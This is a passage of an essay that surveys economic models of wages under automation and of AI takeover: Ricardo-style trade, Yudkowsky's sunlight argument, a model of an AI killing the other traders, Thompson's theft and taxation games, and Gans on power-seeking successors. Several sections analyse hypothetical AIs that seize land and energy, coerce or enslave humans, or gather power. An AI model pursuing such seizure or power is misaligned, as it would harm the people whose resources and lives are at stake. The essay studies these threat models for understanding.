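Two formal models describe how wages change until machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation they need. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises over time. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so extra output in one is worth little without more output in the others.

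At first, automation raises wages. Machines make the automated tasks plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Let *K* be the amount of capital (machines, computers and so on) and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either gets the same amount done in an automated task. Labour stops being scarce when

share of tasks automated = *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*).

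Once some people work at tasks that machines can also do, a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns. With ten times as much capital as labour, this point comes when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. In one of the paper's illustrations, wages rise steeply until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated, then fall by about 85 per cent before automation reaches 91 per cent.

Korinek and Suh also simulate two transitions, one in which machines can do everything after 20 years and one in which they can after five. In both, wages collapse before machines can do everything, after about three years in the faster one. Output then grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. The paper's formulas and starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output at the beginning and 0.5 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two-thirds. If some tasks always remain for humans, wages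 can recover or keep rising. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs, such as priest or judge, for people.

Restrepo reaches a similar result differently. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. All the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or food, is eventually automated. People may keep some other work, perhaps in hospitality and live performance. Their wages can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them, a general form of the one-cent ceiling. Labour's share of income goes to zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't.

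Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and add more to output than they did outside it. A competitive economy would already have made any change that raises output, so wages cannot be that low.

This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's workers begin with no computers, while Korinek and Suh's begin with many machines, which make their labour scarce and valuable. Full automation removes that premium and returns the wage to 0.5, the same wage the formulas give for an economy with no automation. In both models, workers end up at least as well off as they would be without machines, but they can be much worse off than they are today.

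The same reasoning applies to the teacher who earns a cent an hour. That wage is not a disaster if food gets cheaper in the same way as reports, because a person who could grow enough food alone, without AI, could then buy at least as much with wages. The teacher starves because the food still costs two dollars. The most likely reason is that growing it takes land and energy, which AIs also compete for.

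Both papers recognise this. Restrepo says his proof fails if output depends on other scarce resources, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the harm would be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years, even if automation is slow and never finishes.

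Economic models give mixed support to Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant. When AI also does scientific research, each unit produces more and more, and the equations imply that wages rise as well. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research raises wages. Smith's optimism therefore depends on technology improving fast enough to make up for scarce land and energy.

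Restrepo adds that even if wages fell, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This helps a worker who owns land or receives a share of the rent from it, but it would help no one after a takeover, when humans would no longer own the land.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, is more hopeful because of history. According to him, workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of income for at least two centuries, although machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. This record contrasts with Ricardo's later view that machinery could make part of the working population redundant. The least skilled workers' incomes also rose, even as growing populations and better transport exposed them to competition from millions of more capable people. Tabarrok expects humans to own the AIs and to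 spend much of the new wealth on things that other humans make.

The record is a good reason to doubt that gradual automation will ruin workers. Wages also keep rising in Korinek and Suh's basic model if machines take over tasks slowly enough for investment to keep up. But in one of their simulations, a sudden burst of automation makes wages collapse for some years, even though humans always have some tasks left. The record is even weaker evidence about full automation. The capable competitors of the past were people, who took about 20 years to raise, worked limited hours and spent their wages on other people's work. A firm with enough chips can copy an AI in minutes. Tabarrok himself accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed everywhere and always.

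### Horses and sunlight

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem, but in his 2024 reply to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone, he objects that it assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. When cars arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people sent them to the glue factory because feeding them wasn't always profitable. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

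Smith explains what happened to horses in terms of shared resources. Horse feed became cheaper, but city land for stables and people's time to look after the animals became too valuable to use on horses. Humans would be in the same position if the land and energy that support them could produce more if used to run AIs.

Adding energy use to the teaching example shows how this might work, again with invented numbers for the AI. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose the AI draws 1,000 watts. The energy a body uses in an hour would then run the AI for six minutes, enough time to make ten lessons, while the human makes one lesson in that hour. An AI that controlled the energy and cared only about lessons would use it to run another copy of itself. The human would be worth keeping only if the AI needed more than 10,000 watts, and the threshold would be higher still after counting the energy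 lost in growing food.

Tabarrok replies that horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, whereas people can learn new jobs and work with new machines. This is a better reply to predictions about AI in the next few years than to Yudkowsky, who is writing about an AI that can do every job. A more important difference is that horses never traded with anyone. They owned nothing and couldn't leave, so Ricardo's comparison between trading and staying apart didn't apply to them. Humans own the land and the power plants and can pass laws about them, so they are more like the stable owner than the horse. The horse analogy describes what could happen to people who had already lost their property and political power, but it doesn't explain how they would lose them.

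The number of horses in America has since recovered to between six and seven million, largely because people enjoy riding. Similar tastes protect human workers today. Chess programs are far stronger than any person, but the best human players still make a living because people like to watch them. This protection lasts only while those who control the resources have such tastes, and a misaligned AI might not.

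Others hope that a superintelligence would spare Earth because the planet is such a small part of the solar system. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who would like it. Someone could try to sell him a biscuit for $77, but he would have to want it and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use their sunlight to make something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky finds it odd to expect this, and says the same of Native American labour and the land that settlers took.

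Yudkowsky argues convincingly that an AI with no interest in humans would not leave them sunlight just because it had plenty. But his argument assumes that the AI wants as much energy as it can get. He defends this assumption by saying that if a company's AI settled in the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. That is a plausible forecast of what companies want to sell, though a company could also want an AI that stops when its job is done.

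Earth's one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy would not justify much of a fight, so even weak human resistance might deter an AI from taking it. But an AI able to surround the Sun with collectors would probably find humans easy to overpower. An AI still confined to Earth would have more reason to fight, because the planet's power plants and factories would be nearly everything it could get.

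### Ants, briefing costs and forced labour

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 essay that this comparison is misleading because humans and AIs can talk to each other. Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning narrow pipes or chasing other insects off crops, and people could pay them cheaply in sugar. People couldn't get this work by stealing from ants, which also own little worth taking. Grace thinks the main obstacle to trade is that nobody can explain a job to an ant or agree terms with one.

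Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect the ant example to Restrepo's paper. Even an AI far more capable than humans has opportunity costs, so it could gain from trading with much weaker beings. Restrepo's model supports this, but it leaves out the cost of arranging the trade.

In the lesson example, a little extra work for the AI is enough to end the trade. At a price of five reports, the AI saves 18 seconds per lesson. If explaining what it wants and checking the result takes 20 seconds, it does better to make the lesson itself. If that work takes 40 seconds, it should refuse even a free lesson, because making one takes only 36. A shared language reduces this work, as Grace argues, but a very fast AI might still find waiting for an answer tedious. Humans could respond by selling things that need little supervision, but this would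 narrow the range of human jobs. They could also have ordinary AIs check their work, but this would use some of the compute that hiring humans was meant to save.

A more basic objection is that a party strong enough to use force isn't limited to trading or staying apart. In Ricardo's example, neither country can order the other's people to work. If England conquered Portugal, it could still use comparative advantage to decide who should make the wine, but the Portuguese would receive only what England chose to give them. A slave owner can likewise assign jobs efficiently. Humans can follow instructions, which makes them better trading partners than ants but also makes it possible to force them to work.

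Anyone who uses forced labour has to pay for guards, and the workers may hide what they know, work carelessly or sabotage the job. Paying people is often cheaper for work that needs care or initiative. An AI that could watch everyone at almost no expense would lose less this way, but it would also gain little from forcing people to work. If human labour is worth a cent an hour, taking it by force saves a cent an hour. The land and energy those people use could be worth far more to the AI than that saving.

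## A market economy in which one trader can kill the others

Standard market models don't allow for an AI that takes land and energy instead of buying them. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, the 2024 reply to Cowen on the then-new blog Crossing the Rubicon, adds that possibility. The post is mainly for sceptics with a background in economics, so it starts from a model they would know from graduate school and makes only this change.

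### The killing option

The starting point is an exchange economy, in which consumers trade existing goods and produce nothing. Each consumer begins with an endowment that includes some of every good, and always prefers more of any good to less. A consumer's wealth is the value of that endowment at current prices. A textbook theorem guarantees that some set of prices clears the market, meaning that supply equals demand for every good, as it did on the island at two loaves per fish.

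One of the consumers is then a superintelligent AI. Before trade begins, it chooses a number *k*. If *k* = 0, it trades like everyone else. If *k* = 1, it kills all the other consumers and takes their endowments. Its wealth is

(1 − *k*) × (value of its own endowment) + *k* × (value of all endowments).

According to the post's theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

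The island example from earlier shows why. Suppose the baker is the AI and kills the fisher. The baker now owns 12 loaves and 6 fish, worth 24 loaves at the old price of two loaves per fish. The baker spends half of that on bread and half on fish, which buys 12 loaves and 6 fish, everything on the island. The market clears at the old price with only one trader alive. The second half of the theorem holds because peaceful trade can never give the baker more of anything than the island contains. In this example, it gives the baker 6 loaves and 3 fish.

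The post's assumptions support an even stronger conclusion, that the AI kills in every equilibrium. Killing makes the AI richer at any prices, because its victims all owned something valuable, and it can always use more wealth. The one exception mentioned in the post is an AI that would be indifferent because it already gets everything it wants, but the AI in the model always wants more.

The author admits that adding the option "feels almost like cheating", but it shows that traders in ordinary models don't rob one another "because they can't according to the model". Richter and Rubinstein (2024) likewise write in their textbook chapter *Equilibrium in the Jungle* that economic theory "typically ignores the use of power".

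The author also claims, too strongly, that people worried about AI don't bother with such models because all of them would show that an AI has an incentive to kill. In the post's model, the attack always works and destroys nothing. The humans also produce nothing, so the AI loses nothing when they die. One commenter asked for a version in which humans keep producing things the AI wants, and economists have since written such models. Even without production, the result can change if an attack is risky or destructive.

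### An attack that can fail

Suppose an economy contains 100 units of goods, of which the AI would hold 45 through trade. An attack succeeds with probability *q* and destroys a fraction *d* of all the goods. If it fails, the AI is left with nothing. An attack then brings the AI 100*q*(1 − *d*) units on average, so it pays when

*q*(1 − *d*) > 0.45.

| Share of goods destroyed | Chance of success the AI needs |
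|---|---|
| None | more than 45% |
| 10% | more than 50% |
| 25% | more than 60% |
| 40% | more than 75% |
| 55% or more | no chance is high enough |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the post's theorem depends on setting *q* to one and *d* to zero. If a war would destroy enough, even an AI certain to win would prefer to trade. Humans who couldn't win a war might therefore still deter one if they could wreck the data centres and power stations. They would lose that deterrent if the AI found a way to kill people while keeping the machines running.

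The AI's share under peace matters as much as its odds of winning. An AI that held 90 units would gain from attacking only if *q*(1 − *d*) exceeded 0.9, while for one that held 5 the threshold would be 0.05. If fighting destroyed a quarter of the goods, the poorer AI would attack even with a 7 per cent chance of winning. An AI with little property has the most to gain from attacking, although it may also be the least able to do it.

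Attitudes to risk also matter. The post assumes that an extra unit of a good never adds more to a consumer's utility than the unit before it. This makes no difference when victory is certain, but it can make an AI cautious about gambling. If its utility is the square root of the number of units it holds, 45 units give it a utility of 6.7 and 100 units give it 10. It would then need a 67 per cent chance of success to attack, even if fighting destroyed nothing. An AI that values every paperclip equally would not have this caution.

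The author accepts that the model can't show whether an AI would be able to kill everyone, and leaves that question for another post. The author worries that an AI could run many copies of itself and gain a huge technological lead, and cites Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for showing how unaligned AIs that favour copying themselves gain power. Szentes studies whether market forces in an economy of AIs contain the spread of a few machines after a small change in their software. The paper concerns how AIs could become powerful peacefully, so it doesn't supply a value for *q*.

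In the author's view, sceptics who say that AIs will lack the means to kill humans have already taken "a major step forward", and should support safeguards that keep AIs unable to do it, including limits on how powerful or widespread they become. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks *q* is low today. It is weaker against Hanson, who expects competition to keep *q* low without such limits.

### Strength in place of ownership

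Economists had modelled an economy without property rights long before the post. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) keep the goods and tastes of an exchange economy but replace endowments with a ranking of strength. Anyone can take anything from a weaker person at no cost. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which nobody wants something that they could take from a weaker person or from the unclaimed goods. One way to reach such a division is to let the strongest person take their favourite bundle, then the second strongest choose from what remains, and so on down the ranking.

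The weak get something only because everyone in the jungle has a limited capacity to consume. Piccione and Rubinstein note that without that limit the strongest would get everything, as happens in the 2024 post. If an AI is the strongest trader in the 100-unit economy but can use only 30 units, humans keep 70, more than the 55 they would have kept through trade in the earlier illustration. If it can use 80, humans keep 20, and if it can always use more, they keep nothing.

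Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much, but they agree that the desire for wealth has no plausible bound. An AI need not have even the physical limit, unless its designers give it a goal it can fully satisfy. The post's author is "quite optimistic" about such goals, but AIs without limits would outcompete limited ones, both in influencing the world and in attracting users.

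A satisfied AI could still do a lot of damage. In his closing comments, Piccione considers a strong agent that can produce what it wants in several ways and has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for the weaker agent. For example, an AI could get all the electricity it wants by covering either a desert or farmland with solar panels. If it didn't care which, it might choose the farmland, and people would go hungry for no benefit to the AI.

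Economists often praise markets by citing the first welfare theorem, which states that a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is efficient too. A world in which an AI has taken everything it can use may therefore be as efficient as one in which it paid for those things. In one of their examples, merchants with different amounts of gold buy houses from a chief. The richest merchant gets first choice, just as the strongest person does in the jungle.

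Rubinstein, who calls the paper a rhetorical exercise, presents it in lectures as the first class at the "University of the Jungle". He also replies to the argument that markets avoid the waste of fighting. If everyone knows who is stronger, he writes, the weaker person can hand over the goods without resisting. This weakens the hope that the destruction caused by war will protect humans. Suppose the AI is certain to win a war that would destroy 25 of the 100 units. It can demand 75 or more by threatening to fight, and humans who would otherwise lose everything do better to agree. They are safer if the war would destroy 60 units, because the AI would end up with only 40 and its threat would not be believable.

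We can learn little from the model about whether AIs would check one another, because Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the weak to form alliances. Their basic rule also has people robbing only one weaker person at a time. In *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) show that under this rule, other divisions of the goods can also be equilibria once they slightly relax the assumptions about what people want and can consume. For instance, an AI might want chips only together with a power station, while one country owns the chips and another the station. The AI would gain nothing by robbing either country alone, but this protects them only until it can rob both at once.

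### A formal model from before Cowen's challenge

Cowen was wrong to claim in 2023 that not a single model existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had announced one on 26 November 2015 in *New paper* (2015). In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to test the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that AIs with almost any goal would want to gather resources.

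The model divides the universe into regions, one of which could be the Earth. At each step the AI acts in every region, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones, which it can then use in other regions. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. The AI chooses the best plan its resources allow.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that produces new resources without using any up. Suppose an AI doesn't care what happens in a region, but a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. They prove that every optimal plan then includes some action that gets new resources from that region. This can also hold if the AI cares a little about the region. For example, if the region's fate can raise or lower the AI's utility by at most 5, and its resources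 would add 8 elsewhere, the AI will still act there.

A toy example shows what can happen to the inhabitants. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

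Suppose humans live in a region with the pattern 0110 and like it that way, while the AI cares only about another region, which has the pattern 0000. The AI burns all four cells in the human region and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it cared about the human region as well, it would want 1s there too and would leave at most one 0, so 0110 would not survive in that case either.

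The model supports Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would not spare the Earth merely because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, with about 100 million more stored in plants and other living matter. Anyone who argues that an AI would leave this energy alone has to show that collecting it would use more resources than it yields.

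The theorems are less useful for deciding between trade and robbery. Hall and Waser had argued that powerful AIs would cooperate to gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI will do so only while trade brings it more than force would. That is the right comparison, but the theorems count both buying coal from humans and seizing their mines as getting new resources from the humans' region. The theorems also don't cover an attack that uses up missiles or chips, because the definition of a cheap lunch excludes it. They include humans only as part of a region, and they assume the AI can predict exactly what its actions there will do.

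Benson-Tilsen and Soares also raise a problem for AIs with limited goals. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, powerful AI without that restraint might well count as good enough. Limiting the first AI's goals would then give humans little protection.

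Later work supports the use of formal models more than it supports confident predictions. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* includes Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper among the power-seeking theorems. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) built another framework and found some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but concluded that the claim might not predict much. In *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that the "AI doomer types still are dropping the ball". They had formal models by then, though the theorems about killing and cheap lunches don't give the probability of a catastrophe.

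## Thompson's superintelligence that wants zinc: theft, flight, taxation and credit

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, added production, which the 2024 post had left out. In Thompson (2025), *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as it can and does not care about human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own and keep producing. It can buy the zinc at the market price, using cash, effort or computing power, or it can steal it. Cowen had promised to share serious models of AI doom, and he recommended this one on Marginal Revolution as a step towards a literature, not the final word.

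Thompson works through four games, using older ideas about how weak people have lived with strong rulers and bandits. Humans lose one of their defences at each step.

### Punishment and flight

At first, humans can punish theft. Their government can take the zinc back and fine the AI, limit its electricity or computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. It therefore steals only if it expects the government not to act. Suppose humans would lose 8 units if they let a theft go, but only 3 if they recovered the zinc and punished the AI. The government would act, so the AI trades. If humans would lose 12 units by acting, the government would let the theft go, so the AI steals.

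Thompson compares this to ordinary crime, some of which every society tolerates because stopping all of it would take too many resources. An AI could exploit that tolerance by stealing 2 units at a time, since no single theft would be worth spending 3 units to punish. A government that saw the pattern would have good reason to punish the first theft, but Thompson's game leaves this reason out because it is played only once.

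An AI stronger than any government need not fear punishment. Thompson next imagines several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own territory. Each can rob the humans in its territory but not the other AIs. If an AI takes everything, humans permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The local AI may therefore prefer to take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

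*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout 1956) presents a similar idea about American suburbs. Voters have little reason to tell a government what schools or beaches are worth to them, because each hopes to enjoy these things at other people's expense. Tiebout pointed out that they reveal these values by moving. A family with children chooses a town that spends a lot on schools, and somebody else chooses one with a municipal golf course. The model assumes that people move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so jobs don't tie them to a place.

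Zinc producers would find these conditions hard to meet. They could move themselves and their machinery but not the ore, and anyone living on dividends from a mine would lose that income when the AI took it over. Tiebout also assumed that towns below their ideal size want more residents. A rival AI would want human refugees only if they produced more than it could make from the land and energy they used. It would also have to rob them less than the first AI did. Thompson says it might do so if it needed less zinc, were kinder, or had a comparative advantage in stealing. He accepts that humans would have nowhere to go if the AIs colluded.

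### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

Thompson then supposes that humans are trapped under a single AI, drawing on Olson (1993), *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also fought the roving bandits there. Most people in the territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so people produce little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year, and he gets more in total if his victims have a reason to keep working. Olson called this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest". He compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf hunting elk.

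A ruler with a rancher's interest in his subjects may still tax them heavily. Suppose they produce 100 units when he takes 30 per cent, 80 when he takes half, and 50 when he takes 70 per cent. His revenue at those rates is 30, 40 and 35 units, so he takes half, stopping there only because a higher rate would bring in less.

Thompson's AI can tax in the same way. It compares two streams of zinc. Stealing everything brings *S* units now and a smaller amount, *s*, in every later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. Taxing brings *T* units in every period. The comparison depends on the AI's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next period against the present one. A more patient AI has a higher discount factor. The two streams are worth

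taxing: *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* ÷ (1 − δ)

stealing: *S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s* ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the threshold discount factor is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Stealing brings an extra 4 units now and loses 4 units in every later period. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values those losses at 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which adds up to 4, so it is indifferent between taxing and stealing. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 units and stealing only 28. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals, where *s* is what it can still get after people have fled.

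Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind can have backups and no natural lifespan. But a long life isn't enough to make it patient if it might lose its territory. Suppose it values all periods equally but has a 60 per cent chance of losing control to a rival or a successor in each period. It will act as if its discount factor were 0.4, and steal. Olson made the same point about kings. A king who expects to rule for only a year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it, so his subjects have reason to wish him a long life.

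Fast growth also makes an AI discount future zinc more heavily. If its capital doubles every six months, a unit of zinc invested today is worth four units in a year, so a unit that arrives next year is worth only a quarter as much as one today. The yearly discount factor is therefore 0.25. Hanson expects an economy that doubles every few months. An AI in that economy might steal no matter how long it planned to live, unless human zinc production grew about as fast as the AI's other investments.

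Some alignment researchers have suggested giving AIs short-term goals, since an AI that ignores the distant future has less reason to gather power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with short-term goals would steal from people rather than tax them as a patient one would. He is right about an AI that can already take what it wants, but the researchers hope that an AI with short-term goals would never put in the years of work needed to gain that power.

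The survivors are much poorer than they would be under free trade. If they still produce 10 units under taxation, they keep 4 and get nothing for the other 6, whereas an AI in a market would have to pay for every unit it took. In Thompson's taxation game the AI never trades, because taxing brings it more in every period. This stage of Thompson's argument is about how a conqueror treats its subjects after a takeover, so someone who fears a takeover could accept all of it.

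He adds that the AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who expect to keep some of their zinc produce more. Olson doubted that any autocrat could make such a promise fully credible, since no judge can overrule an absolute ruler. Olson knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property.

### Payment in advance

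The last game gives the AI only one chance to take from humans, as could happen if many AIs had insecure claims to the same zinc. The AI has no future income to protect, so it seems certain to steal. Thompson found a possible way to avoid this outcome in Leeson (2007), *Trading with Bandits*, a study of trade inland from the Angolan coast in the late nineteenth century.

Traders there travelled in caravans, most often of 70 or 80 people, and collected ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages for export. They controlled the supply of guns, so they were often stronger than the villagers, and they could escape to the coast with whatever they stole. The villagers couldn't run away or strike back. Leeson, who used the reports of about twenty European travellers, argues that the villagers protected themselves by keeping very little in stock. A trader who wanted rubber had to hand over cloth,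 alcohol or tobacco first and then wait months or even years while the villagers collected it. The debt gave him a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other caravans.

Thompson's humans do the same with zinc. If they produce a lot, the AI takes it all, so they produce only enough to live on until it pays in advance. Suppose the AI gets 5 units from a completed trade, 3 from ignoring humans and doing something else, and 1 from stealing what little they have. The zinc it pays for arrives one period later, so the trade is worth 5δ, where δ is the AI's discount factor. The AI pays if δ is at least 0.6. Otherwise it ignores the humans, and they stay at subsistence.

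Thompson's payoffs contradict his claim that humans do worse in each game than in the one before. Humans get as much from selling on credit as from free trade, and more than under taxation. The AI's payoffs also change between games. In the taxation game, it gets less from trading than from robbing people who have stopped producing much. If that were still true in the credit game, it would rob the humans at subsistence and never offer credit. Thompson could defend the change by saying that people living at subsistence have even less to steal.

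Credit gave African villagers little protection from caravans that wanted slaves, because villagers could leave rubber in the forest but couldn't hide themselves. Travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the nineteenth century but often mention it in the second half, after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and as ivory, rubber and wax became more important. An AI that wanted land, energy or the ore itself would be more like the slavers than the rubber traders, since what it wanted would already be there to take.

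Competition between caravans mattered too. Leeson reasons that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid villagers barely more than they had at subsistence. Some villagers did much better than that. One European complained that people with plenty of cloth would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

### An AI that can run the mine itself

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares too little about the future. But if humans cannot punish the AI, his argument also depends on the AI earning more with human producers than without them. He defends this premise in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage.

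A small change to his numbers, which Thompson doesn't consider, shows that his argument depends heavily on that footnote. Suppose the AI seizes the mine and runs it with its own machines, earning 7 units a period after subtracting what those machines could have earned elsewhere. Stealing still brings 10 units now, then 7 in every later period, while taxing brings 6 in every period. Stealing is better in every period, so the AI prefers it however patient it is. At a discount factor of 0.9, stealing is worth 73 units and taxing 60.

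| What the AI gets per period after the seizure | Discount factor at which taxing is at least as good |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.5 or more |
| 4 units | 0.67 or more |
| 5 units | 0.8 or more |
| 6 units or more | none |

Replacing human workers would probably have an upfront cost. Suppose the machines cost 20 units and begin work in the next period. An AI with a discount factor below 0.5 still steals and leaves the discouraged humans to produce what they will. Between 0.5 and about 0.94, it taxes them. Above 0.94, it seizes the mine and builds the machines, because one extra unit per period over a very long time repays the expense. In this version, patience protects humans only up to a point, and the immortal AI that Thompson finds reassuring is the most likely to replace them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the AI's independence from humans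 as a separate variable.

The self-sufficient AI that Thompson discusses has no interest in what humans own. It would have little reason to steal, though it might do great damage by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse. But if the AI wants nothing humans have, it is hard to see what they would pay with. An AI that doesn't need human work but wants the land and energy humans live on is more dangerous, because it could seize whatever they offered as payment.

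His remarks on enslavement depend on the same premise. An AI that owned people would be a "rational slave-owner", he writes, and would give them food, healthcare and education wherever these raised their output enough. It would have no reason to torture them if torture made them less productive. By the same logic, it would have no reason to look after people who would never work again, such as the very old or the incurably ill. Olson observed that hunter-gatherers seldom had reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to justify guarding them. An AI would likewise have no reason to keep human slaves if their work were worth less to it than their food, as in the earlier example of the teacher.

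### Gans's AI that fears what it might create

Thompson's AI already has the power to take what it wants. In an earlier paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examines whether an AI would try to get that power. He starts from the jungle economy of Piccione and Rubinstein, in which the strong take from the weak. His paperclip AI begins with no strength but can use resources to gain some. If extra strength always lets it seize more than the resources it used to gain that strength, it keeps going until it is stronger than everyone and owns everything.

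Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, much as a firm hires specialists, and that gaining power takes an AI whose goal is power. Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 tonnes of metal and could switch on a power-seeking AI able to seize the other 990 tonnes in the world. The new AI would be stronger than its creator and would want the metal for its own purposes, so it would take the 10 tonnes too, and the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the power-seeker off, for the same reason that humans might hesitate to switch on a paperclip AI.

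The paperclip AI can still use research AIs, which can't rob it and share its reason for not creating an AI that could. Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, so they couldn't make humans worse off. That goes too far even on his assumptions, because an AI that only trades could still outbid people for land and energy.

The argument also works only if the paperclip AI is almost sure that its creation would betray it. If it thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the power-seeker would hand over all 1,000 tonnes, the gamble would be worth 20 tonnes on average, twice what it has, and an AI that values every tonne equally would take it. The argument does not cover humans, who might build a power-seeking AI directly, perhaps for an army.

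Gans considers two further ways his result could fail. First, the paperclip AI might be able to write the new AI's goals so that it delivered the metal and then stopped. He doubts this, because the power-seeking AI could never be certain that its job was done and would keep gathering power in case it needed more. Second, an AI might be able to make itself stronger without creating a separate agent, while keeping its original goals. Gans says he can't settle whether that is possible. If it is, the restraint he describes disappears and the AI again seizes everything. Thompson assumes that his AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates, so he can't rely on this restraint either.

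The legal scholar Peter Salib later made a similar case without the mathematics in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He disputes the usual assumption that any capable AI with a goal would try to make itself more capable. An improved version might have different goals from the original and would want to keep them. Salib argues that an AI might need to understand its own workings well enough to foresee this change and stop in time. He told the Lawfare podcast that the danger is lower if AIs learn to recognise this risk before they become able to improve themselves.

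*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the opposite: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." It suggests that an AI might become able to understand and edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or might design a successor that is easier to understand. Either would help with the problem that worries Salib. The paperclip AI is also an awkward example for Gans, because a goal as simple as counting paperclips should be easier to pass on than most. An AI could also become stronger with little risk to its goal by running the same software on ten times as many chips, which would let it think faster or in more places at once.

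## Mohseni's bargaining model: when exchange stops protecting humans

Thompson's superintelligence keeps its human zinc producers only while doing so gets it more than running the mine itself would. Aydin Mohseni's paper of November 2026 builds a general model around that comparison. Mohseni asks how long "mutualism", biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners, could last between humans and an AI that keeps getting more capable.

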